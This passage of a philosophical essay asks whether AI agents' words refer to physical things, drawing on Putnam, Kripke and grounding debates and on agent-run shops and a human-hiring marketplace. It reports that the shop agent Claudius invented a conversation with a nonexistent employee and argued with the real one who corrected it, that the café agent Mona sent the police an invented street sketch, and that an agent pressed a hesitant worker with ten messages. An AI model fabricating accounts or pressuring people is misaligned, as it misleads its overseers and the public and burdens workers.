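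Suppose an engineer connects the agent to a simulation of a chemical plant, and the agent takes it for a real one. When the agent requests 60 °C, the simulated vessel warms up, a reading comes back, and the agent adjusts the setpoint. The agent has effective reference to the state of the simulation. For the steel vessel described in its instructions, all three conditions fail, starting with control, because the agent's requests don't heat any steel. A manager with the same screens would make the same mistake. Either could discover it through a link outside the simulation, such as asking a customer whether the goods have arrived.

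If an agent hires a contractor to insulate a steam pipe, and the contractor does nothing but send photographs of an older job, the agent has neither control nor feedback. It lacks control because the contractor would have done nothing whatever the agent had asked for, and it lacks feedback because the photographs would look just as good if the work had been done properly. This is worse than a faulty sensor because a dishonest contractor can respond to each new check with a better forgery, while a sensor's rate of false confirmations doesn't rise because someone relies on it.

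The manager at the desk is no harder to deceive than the agent, but can get up and look at the pipe. The agent has to send somebody else, who might also lie. It can reduce this risk by using people who don't know each other, or by reading a temperature sensor further along the pipe, but it can't look for itself. Being able to look is an advantage of having a body, although the example of the colourless liquids shows that looking does not always settle the matter.

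### The thermostat objection

An ordinary thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. If someone turns the dial, the room temperature changes to match. A thermometer supplies the feedback and a switch makes the correction. If this is enough for effective reference, the notion may seem too broad to be useful.

Effective reference is different from belief. We can allow that a simple thermostat has effective reference, for one quantity in one room, without agreeing with McCarthy that it believes the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Searle objected that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere, and we could no longer learn from AI research what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He thought people attribute beliefs to tools because tools are extensions of human purposes.

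Its effective reference is also very limited. Dennett, in *True Believers*, points out that the same device, attached to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It has too few connections to the world for its states to be specifically about heat. Dennett imagines adding more: an eye to detect shivering people, an ear, some geography, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else without the device registering the change. Dennett sees no magic moment at which real representation begins, only a difference of degree, and even a person would miss some substitutions, as in Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth.

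The same applies to agents. An agent that only sends a number to a single address can't tell sugar solution from oil. One that also gets photographs, weights and answers from a technician is much harder to mislead, because a simulation would have to fake all of these consistently. The thermostat turns off the heating in a cold room if somebody holds a candle under it, because it has no other readings to check against.

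*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a sharper test for when we are justified in saying that something has wants and beliefs. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs, and no single chemical mechanism accounts for exactly those behaviours. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. An agent comes closer to passing the test if it can get a liquid to 60 °C by ordering it warm, writing to a technician or setting a heater.

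### Meaning and control

Another objection is that the three conditions change the subject, because they are about getting things done and the original question was what makes an agent's words refer to things.

One philosophical tradition holds that the two are closely connected. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken's behaviour towards a kind of caterpillar might count as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, if that behaviour is useful exactly when they are poisonous. This approach is now called success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) explains how J. T. Whyte later extended it to all beliefs. On Whyte's account, what makes a belief true is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will fulfil the believer's desires.

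The theory has trouble with unforeseen obstacles. A person may be right that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard and still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte proposed that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay replies that people often act without this belief. If we define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and uninformative. Nanay keeps a modest version limited to mental states that directly guide action. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revised versions do not solve the problem either.

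Effective reference avoids the difficulty because it does not derive meaning from success. It takes the meaning of "60 °C" as given and depends on whether the agent can bring about that temperature. A locked cupboard or a broken heater removes the agent's control without changing what its instructions mean. The objection is partly correct, because the three conditions presuppose that the agent's instructions describe something, and they do not explain how.

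The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised a further worry about theories like Ramsey's, that content can't explain success if success defines content. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends the theories against this charge. A similar worry applies to effective reference, since "the agent succeeded because it had effective reference" explains very little. The calibrated probe, the wiring and the technician's training explain the success. But saying that the agent had effective reference still implies more than a record of past successes does. It implies that the agent would have got 40 °C if it had asked for 40, and that it would have noticed and responded if the liquid had stayed cold.

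## Borrowing reference from other speakers

Effective reference requires that an agent's instructions describe something. If an agent orders elm logs but doesn't mean elm by "elm", no delivery can be right or wrong. But the agent may know elms only from text and be unable to tell an elm from a beech. Many people are in much the same position, and in the 1970s several philosophers explained how they can still talk about elms.

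### How people refer to things they can't recognise

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One was that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both were right, two people in the same psychological state could not use the same word for different things.

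Hilary Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody can distinguish the two without chemistry. In 1750 a speaker on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they both called "water", but one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam's explanation is that people tie such a word to samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around them have called "water", and it may take centuries to find out what that liquid is.

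In a more everyday example, Putnam confessed that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" was still true only of elms, because other people can tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear or sell gold rings need the word "gold", for example, but only a few people need to be able to test whether a ring is really gold. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he also used the word "molybdenum" while admitting that he didn't know whether anyone could make pots out of it. Using a word with the meaning that others fix for it is called deference.

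Saul Kripke described something similar for names in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman may be unable to say anything that distinguishes him from Murray Gell-Mann, but can still talk about Feynman. Kripke explained this by a chain of speakers. Somebody gives a person or thing a name, others pick up the name from them, and each new user intends to use it for the same person or thing as the previous user did. Kripke also warned against circularity. If I decide to use "Glunk" for the man I call "Glunk", I have named nobody. There must be some independent way of settling who Glunk is.

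*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) extended the point from words to thoughts. In its example, a patient who has had arthritis for years tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient gives up the idea. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community that differs only in that its doctors use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this second community the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone he learned the word from had that notion.

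A chain of use can also fail to preserve reference. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland. As *Proper name change* (1998) retells the case, Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake, thinking he was following local usage. We got the name through him, so on a simple version of Kripke's picture we should still be using it for the mainland, but we use it for the island. Noonan notes that Kripke had already allowed for chains that don't preserve reference, for instance because a user doesn't intend to follow the person before. But Marco Polo did have that intention, and the reference changed anyway. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive shift came only in the 16th century, long after his death. Michaelson (2022) defends a version of the causal theory that can accommodate such switches, so the example need not refute the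 theory. It does show that a word's reference can change even when every speaker intends to follow earlier usage.

### An order for elm logs

Suppose a furniture maker's agent orders two cubic metres of elm logs from a timber yard. The agent receives only text, so it can't tell elm from beech by sight. Unlike Putnam, it could write a page on how they differ, because a language model has learned from many descriptions of both trees. But those descriptions don't determine what it ordered. If the agent had swapped them and believed that elms have smooth grey bark and beeches have lopsided leaves, it would still have ordered elm, just as Burge's patient was talking about arthritis even when he said something false about it.

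The order is for elm because of how botanists, foresters and timber merchants use the word. Similarly, "cubic metre" gets its meaning from an agreed standard. The technician's message in the earlier example was about a particular beaker, but any two cubic metres of elm will satisfy this order, and the yard decides which to load. The yard may also choose the species, since the order doesn't name one.

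If the agent orders elm and the yard sends beech, the yard has made a mistake. If the furniture maker wanted beech and the agent ordered elm because it confused the two words, the yard fills the order correctly by sending elm, and the mistake is the agent's. We can assign blame this way only because "elm" has a meaning that neither the agent nor the yard can change by being confused.

Some words mean different things to different groups. In Britain a sycamore is a kind of maple, and in North America it is a kind of plane tree. A person usually learns one use first, but a language model learns from both at once. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, which could leave the reference of some of its words indeterminate, though they say that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. The address on an order may determine which tree the word refers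 to, because a timber yard in Yorkshire will read "sycamore" in the British sense. An agent that has the American tree in mind will then get the wrong wood, even from an honest supplier.

Kripke's warning about circles matters more if the yard is also automated. Suppose its stock program labels each stack with whatever word the last customer used for it, and the customer's agent orders timber by whatever word is on the stack. Both programs could use "elm" for the same stack without anyone having checked the wood. The word would still mean elm in the wider world, but nothing would connect the yard's labels to its timber. If this went on for years and people came to use the word in the same way, its meaning in that trade might change, as the meaning of "Madagascar" did. Somebody has to be able to recognise elm, though it need not be the buyer or the seller.

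### Whether a language model belongs to the speech community

So far the example assumes that an agent can defer to other speakers as Putnam did. Mandelkern and Linzen give the fullest argument that a language model's words can get their reference this way. Their argument is as follows.

1. A word refers because of the history of its use in a speech community, and not because of what the individual speaker believes, has experienced or can recognise.
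2. Anyone who belongs to the community can therefore use the word to refer, even if they know almost nothing about the thing.
3. A language model learns from text whose words have such histories.
4. The model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.
5. Therefore the model's words refer.

They support the first two premises with a story about Luke, a logic student. All he has read about the mathematician Peano is the false sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though everything substantive he believes about Peano fits Gödel better. A model trained on the same sentence has as much information about Peano as Luke does.

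Mandelkern and Linzen call the fourth premise the central question. Models converse in ordinary ways, which supports the premise, but someone might object that a speaker must intend to refer. If this means intending to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case refutes it, because he would then be talking about Gödel. It is more plausible that a speaker need only intend the word to have whatever reference it has in the community. Children meet this requirement without being able to say anything about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet it, and whether a model itself refers as well as its words.

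They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano. They think most people would accept that Izzy's words refer. That may be right, but Izzy also has a human brain and wants to get out, which may be why we so readily count him as one of us. The example is better evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference than that a language model's words refer.

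#### Ostertag's objection to history alone

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes the first premise. He calls the view that a word's history is enough for it to refer to something "naïve externalism" and argues that it can't explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another.

His argument starts from an account of explanation on which "why?" always means "why this rather than that?" A good answer cites something present in one case and missing in the other. For example, paresis is a complication of syphilis that develops in only about one in ten untreated people. Still, if John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, the history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ here, but it doesn't explain why the word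 refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every sample of water that anyone ever named also contained oxygen. In the same way, every elm that anyone pointed at was also a tree and a large amount of wood, so the history of "elm" involves all three.

Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could fill the gap, so that "water" refers to H₂O because chemists reserve the word for pure samples. But chemists also use it less strictly. A chemist who asks a colleague for warm water for a water bath will accept ordinary water, while one studying an isotope-sensitive reaction means something more exact by the word. We would need to defer to the right uses by the right experts, and Ostertag doubts that a theory that doesn't appeal to beliefs and abilities can explain how anyone does this.

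Mandelkern and Linzen could reply by adding the thin intention to the first premise, so that history and intention together fix reference. As Ostertag points out, Kripke's own picture required an intention at each link. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, arguing that models can't plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires and that deference can't replace those intentions.

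Another reply is that people selected what these words refer to long ago. Whoever introduced "elm" was naming a kind of tree, not its wood, and later speakers inherit the result. This answers the question about oxygen without attributing anything to the model. It doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is whether a link in the chain can pass on a word without intending to. An agent does behave like a deferential speaker. If someone at the yard tells it that "sycamore" means maple in Yorkshire, it can change its order, much as Burge's patient gave up his view when the doctor corrected him. Whether this behaviour amounts to an intention depends on what intentions are, and philosophers disagree about that.

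#### The internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the first premise for a deeper reason. They are internalists, who hold that meaning depends on the speaker's mind. In their view, people refer to things by using words with intentions and a model of the world, and the words themselves don't refer. They argue that even if outside facts help determine what a word refers to, the speaker's mental states determine how it comes to refer. They also dispute the fourth premise, arguing that models lack intentions and can't locate themselves in physical or social space, and so would be very odd members of a community.

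They add that the examples cover only a narrow class of words, mostly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what the history of "democracy" leads back to, and a model that writes "here" has no obvious location for the word to pick out. They first call Mandelkern and Linzen's claim valid within that class, but this is hard to reconcile with their later denial that any of a model's words refer.

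This restriction affects an order for materials less than it affects an essay. "Elm" and "water" belong to the favourable class, and the agent can replace "here" and "now" with a delivery address and a date. As a compromise, Baggio and Murphy also suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons without the model referring to them, because the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it. They want to keep at least this much so that we can call a model's statements true or false. An agent's report that the elm has arrived must likewise be about the elm, since otherwise it could never be wrong.

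Baggio and Murphy ask whether anything of philosophical interest would follow if engineers trained an equally fluent model entirely on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the model's words would lack the right history, at least until it began to talk with people. But its first order for elm logs would be identical to any other, and the yard would send elm. The dispute therefore matters to whether the agent has said anything, but much less to what arrives, because the people at the yard only need to know what "elm" means themselves.

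### Texts and live measurements

Floridi and colleagues are less generous, and conclude from the same dependence on other people that language models only circumvent the grounding problem.

An example shows how their human route and model route differ. Suppose someone wants to know whether elm lasts under water. On the human route, the person looks it up and interprets what the book says. The person can also draw on experience, such as having seen old elm piles in a harbour. On the model route, the person types the question, software breaks it into tokens (the short pieces of text that the model processes), the model produces more tokens, and the person interprets them. The model itself came from training on human texts that had been broken into tokens. Neither training the model nor answering the question includes a step that corresponds to seeing the piles.

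The people who wrote the texts a model learns from connected their words to things through perception and action, reliable flows of information, and taking part in a community where people must justify what they say. Floridi and colleagues think a model inherits the patterns this work left in the texts, but not the ability to do the work. They say a model learns that people call Paris the capital of France, not that it is the capital.

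This describes the elm order fairly well, but it fits a live measurement less easily. Suppose the furniture maker asks how warm the liquid in the steel vessel is, and the agent reads the probe and answers 57.4 °C. Floridi and colleagues judge an answer against what a well-informed person could draw from reliable content, which they define as text written by people. Nobody had written down this temperature before the probe measured it. Either the reading doesn't count as content, and a correct report of it is a hallucination, or the scheme includes content that no person wrote and that depends on the liquid's actual temperature.

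Floridi and colleagues take the second option. They say that tool output is still content, which enters the model as tokens like everything else, and that more content doesn't ground anything. They also don't think better sensors would help. A robot has a richer connection to its surroundings than a thermostat has, but in their view it still processes representations and doesn't experience the things themselves.

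That reply fits their demand for experience, but it blurs a distinction between a book and a probe. They list reliable flows of information from the world among the things that connect human words to objects, and the probe provides such a flow. A book gives the agent observations its author has already made. People agreed on the probe's scale, calibrated it and put it in the vessel, but the observation it provides is new. An accurate diagram would need another arrow, from the world through an instrument to the model. The agent would still be borrowing its connection to the world, so "circumvent" may remain the right word, but it would be borrowing a working channel for new information as well as existing sentences. Floridi and colleagues restrict their model to a single question and answer, and they argue that repeating ungrounded steps won't produce grounding. This leaves open whether a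 step that includes a new measurement is ungrounded in the same sense.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. Gubelmann traces the problem to the theory Harnad was criticizing, which holds that people think in the symbols of an inner "language of thought". Nobody communicates with those symbols, so it is reasonable to ask what gives them meaning. People do communicate with words, and they follow shared norms that determine that "this is a dog" can make a claim about an animal and that a random string of letters can't. On this pragmatic view, a word doesn't need a separate link to the world to have meaning. Models can pick up the norms from patterns in how people use words in text.

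Gubelmann illustrates this by extending the octopus story. In the original, the octopus fails when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. Gubelmann lets it tap a second cable, between two islanders who are experts at fending off bears and discuss nothing else. After enough listening, it could give good advice without ever having encountered a stick. It had needed more conversation on the subject rather than a different kind of input.

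Coelho Mollo and Millière think the numbers inside the model need grounding. Whether training grounds them is a separate question from what the model's words mean. Gubelmann sees no reason to treat the numbers as symbols in a language of thought, partly because models in 2024 were poor at systematic deduction. Models have since become much better at it, which weakens this part of the argument. Gubelmann said the conclusion would need another look if research produced decisive reasons to posit such a language. Skill at deduction may not be decisive, since it doesn't show what goes on inside the model.

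Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within norm-governed practices but that models don't take part in them, because a model can't give reasons for a claim or answer for it. Their own example of a hallucination complicates this. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist. Floridi and colleagues are right that nobody held the chatbot responsible, but a tribunal treated its words as false information from the airline and made the airline pay. Likewise, if the agent told the yard something false, the furniture maker might have to answer for it. This supports Gubelmann's view that use and norms can give a model's words a definite meaning, as long as somebody is accountable for them.

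The pragmatic view leaves some practical difficulties unsolved. Gubelmann distinguishes the philosophical problem, which would disappear if theorists thought about language differently, from engineering problems, which would remain. For example, a better theory of meaning won't enable a system to recognise elm.

### When the logs arrive

Suppose the yard delivers beech with a note marked "2 m³ elm". Deference gives the agent's word "elm" a referent, which makes the note false and entitles the furniture maker to a refund. But it doesn't help the agent discover the mistake. The agent reads "elm", understands it as everyone else does, and records the delivery as correct.

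Putnam says that people who buy or even sell gold rings don't need to be able to recognise gold, provided that fake gold is uncommon and they can easily consult an expert when in doubt. These conditions are facts about a society, not about the meaning of a word, and an agent that orders materials relies on them too. The conditions sometimes fail. In 1750 no expert on Earth could have distinguished a barrel of XYZ from a barrel of water, although "water" already referred only to H₂O.

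Experts can identify elm, so the agent can ask someone to saw a thin disc from one of the logs and post it to a specialist in wood anatomy. In elm, the largest pores form a distinct ring in each year's growth, with wavy bands of smaller pores outside it, while in beech the pores are small and more evenly spread. The specialist writes back "beech". The agent relies on deference to understand that word too, but unlike the word on the delivery note, it depended on the wood the specialist examined. The order could refer to elm without anyone going near a tree that day, but the agent learns something from the check only if the disc came from the right stack.

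## Hired people as intermediaries

The wood specialist in the elm case used training that the agent lacked to answer a narrow question. Most hired work needs less expertise and more improvisation. Suppose an agent that looks after a rented storage building hires somebody for an hour and writes: "Please change the filter on the air unit in the back room and tell me how dirty the old one was."

The worker first has to interpret the message. "Change" could mean cleaning the filter and turning it round, but a person who finds a new filter in a box by the door will assume that the new one goes in. Then the worker has to find the right unit, since each of the two rooms at the back has one on the wall. The worker switches the unit off before opening it and puts the cover back afterwards without being told to. One of the cover's clips has gone stiff, and easing it off without snapping it takes some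 skill. The worker's reply includes a photograph of the dirty filter and mentions a damp patch on the wall behind the unit, which the agent hadn't asked about.

A fixed sensor, such as a temperature probe, could not have detected the damp and would have kept giving normal readings while the wall rotted. People can send back more kinds of information because they notice things that nobody thought to ask about.

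Common sense complicates the control condition, though. If the agent had asked the technician to heat the beaker to 600 °C, the technician would have written back instead of trying. When instructions are sensible, a person often carries out what the agent meant more reliably than a machine would, because people correct small mistakes. When they aren't, the outcome no longer follows the instruction. This is usually good, but it makes the agent's record of successes harder to interpret, because someone may have corrected some of its orders without saying so.

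### Agreeing on which room

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how two people establish that they mean the same thing. This is the communicative sense of "grounding" from the earlier table. In their account, each contribution to a conversation requires one person to present something and the other to give evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant answer or the right next action. They carry on until both believe that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. The standard is higher for a telephone number, which listeners often repeat back in groups of digits, than for gossip.

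People also share the effort of making themselves understood. It takes less effort for the agent to write "the back room" and the worker to ask "the one with the sink?" than for the agent to compose a description that nobody could misread. How much effort such repairs take depends on the medium. Two people in the same room can point, interrupt, and see what the other is looking at. Text messages allow none of this, but they leave a record that both sides can reread, and they give the writer time to revise. The agent is no worse off in this respect than anyone else who manages a job by text. The worker can partly make up for the lack of pointing by sending a photograph with one unit circled.

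The worker and the agent also both have to remember what they agreed. People seldom forget such things overnight, but if the scaffold's summary drops the detail about the sink, the agent loses track of which room they settled on. Its message the next day about "the other unit" may then send the worker to the wrong place.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The stiff clip is a small example of tacit knowledge, skill that a person has but can't fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out what cyclists do to stay upright. They steer into the direction in which they are falling, and for a given angle of lean the curvature of the turn must be

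curvature ∝ 1 / speed².

To correct the same lean at twice the speed, a cyclist should steer a curve a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who learns it will still fall off. An agent could send the formula to somebody on a bicycle, but it wouldn't help them balance.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that written instructions were not enough to build a new kind of laser. In the early 1970s he studied British physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although the design had been published, Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody got a laser working from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built one. A go-between who had never built one could not teach them how, and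 even long contact with an expert did not guarantee success. Collins later gave one reason why written sources fell short. Certain electrical leads had to be short, and some builders had kept them short only because they copied the layout of a working laser. They could not have put this in a paper because they didn't know that it mattered.

An agent that knows the laser only from text is in the go-between's position. It could forward every article on the subject and still teach nobody to build one. But the agent doesn't have to teach anyone if it orders a working laser from a physicist who has built several. That laser will have the short leads, even if neither the agent nor the physicist ever mentions them. A hired worker can supply skill that the agent could not have written down, but only if the worker has that skill.

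A trial from the summer of 2025 tested whether language models help inexperienced people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks working on biology tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the first group (5.2 per cent) and five in the second (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small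 negative one.

Models helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to them raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Collins would have expected this difference between computer and laboratory work, but the laboratory trial does not directly test an agent that hires people. Its participants decided for themselves what to ask and when, whereas a hired worker would follow the agent's plan. They were all novices, so the trial doesn't measure what a trained technician adds. It also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

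An agent that needs skilled work should hire somebody who already has the skill, so it needs a way to identify such people. Interviews mostly test what candidates can put into words, so they are a poor test of tacit knowledge. Human employers have the same difficulty and use references, certificates and trial shifts. An agent can use all of these, each time relying on the judgement of somebody who has watched the candidate work, much as it defers to experts about the meaning of "elm".

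### A marketplace with more workers than work

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in early February 2026. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed it with a cofounder, Patricia Tani. An agent searches the profiles by skill, place and price, or posts a paid task and waits for applicants. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* compares hiring someone this way to calling an outside service through an API, and compares the worker to a hardware peripheral. The site holds the payment until the worker submits photographic proof.

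Workers signed up much faster than jobs were posted. The founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. On 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active listings. That is about one for every 1,800 workers, although one listing can have places for several people. Even a job with many applicants could go undone. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes describes a $40 job, collecting a parcel from a post office, that attracted 30 applicants but was not completed.

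The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for two days without earning anything. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour, so he began to apply for jobs. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and set off by taxi. While he was on the way, his contact changed the meeting point, and when he arrived, the flyers weren't ready. Every task he found was advertising for AI startups.

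None of the problems in this account arose because a word failed to refer. Rogers knew what flyers were, and so, in the relevant sense, did whoever wrote the listing. The job fell through because the flyers were not where they should have been, a mistake human employers also make. Adi's ten messages are a failure of Clark and Brennan's second phase, acceptance, because Rogers had given no sign of accepting the offer and the agent just presented it again.

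The most careful later evidence comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit of public listings collected on 31 May 2026. After promotional and similar posts were removed, it covered 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The sites labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, which came from 20 displayed names. The labels may be unreliable, because some come from the users themselves. Even so, RentAHuman, which is famous for letting software hire people, seems to have served mainly people who wanted to hire other people. Even when an agent posts a listing, a company or developer has usually connected it to the platform, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out.

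Of the listings, 48.5 per cent called for action in the physical world. Workers have little room to ask what a listing means before applying. Requesters asked for written confirmation at the end of the job in about 58 per cent of the listings and a photograph in 37 per cent, but proof of where the worker had been in only 11 per cent. The contractor with pictures of an older job could supply a photograph without a location. YeckehZaare studied what requesters asked for, not what workers did, so the audit doesn't show how often the jobs succeeded. Slightly more than half of the listings were already marked as cancelled, with no reason given.

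By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. Its front page suggests sending someone to inspect a shop front, collect a package or document an event. In two of these three jobs, the worker only observes and reports back. This may be the more valuable service for an agent, which can order goods online but can't see whether a shop's window is broken.

### Shops with software managers and human staff

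Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, have tried longer working relationships. In 2025 they let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves when it messaged the company.

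The physical side of this arrangement worked, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that the agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and argued with the real employee who pointed this out. The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, although it needed people to make deliveries. Anthropic never established what had triggered the episode.

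For the second phase, the companies switched to newer models and gave the agent better software, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that the business grew to three cities and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. None of these changes gave the agent new contact with the goods, so lack of contact can't have been the main cause of the earlier losses. People still had to deliver the items, stock the shelves and protect the agent from its customers. One customer nearly got it to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, a type of contract that a 1958 US law forbids.

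In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which received $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Another agent, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, took charge of a café in Stockholm. PBS's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that baristas make and serve the coffee while Mona handles almost everything else.

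The café offers the clearest examples of an agent that doesn't know the place it manages. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas told it they couldn't cook them, so it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that the agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, using an invented sketch of a street it had never seen.

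A person who had stood in the café for a minute would probably have made neither the egg order nor the sketch. But one sentence about the kitchen would have prevented the egg order, and a barista with a phone and a tape measure could have prevented the sketch. The agent was already messaging the baristas on Slack, so it could have asked them. It lacked a fact about the room and the habit of checking such facts before acting. The oven is a different kind of mistake, because the danger of heating whole eggs that way is common knowledge and many texts mention it.

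The agent also made mistakes that a human manager with a list of past orders would have handled better, even without visiting Stockholm. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who blames the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. When a past order drops out of that text, the agent loses track of it.

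Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco store, also had a memory failure. In August 2026 it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The lateness was on record, so nobody needed to be in the shop to see it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

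Neither business has made a profit. By 11 May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on setup. In September, technews (2026) reported in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* that both were still running at a loss, with high rents and wages to pay, although Andon Labs saw improvement with each better model. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. These figures count against the agents as managers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent can borrow contact with the physical world, because the café still serves the customers who come in, and a café with a human owner can also fail for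 lack of customers.

### Whether only the worker refers

A critic could accept all of this and still say that only the baristas referred to any eggs. On this view, the agent's message merely prompted them, as an alarm clock prompts somebody to get up without referring to the morning.

The critic is right that the worker sometimes settles what an instruction is about. Nothing in the agent's message distinguished the two back rooms until the worker asked about the sink. But we can test how much the worker contributes by varying the worker and the message separately. If the agent sends the message about the filter to ten competent people, they will open the unit in different ways but all replace the filter. If it sends one person ten different messages, it will get ten different results. In both cases the result depends on the message. If the message were "make the back room nicer", the result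 would depend mostly on the worker's taste, and the critic would have a much better case.

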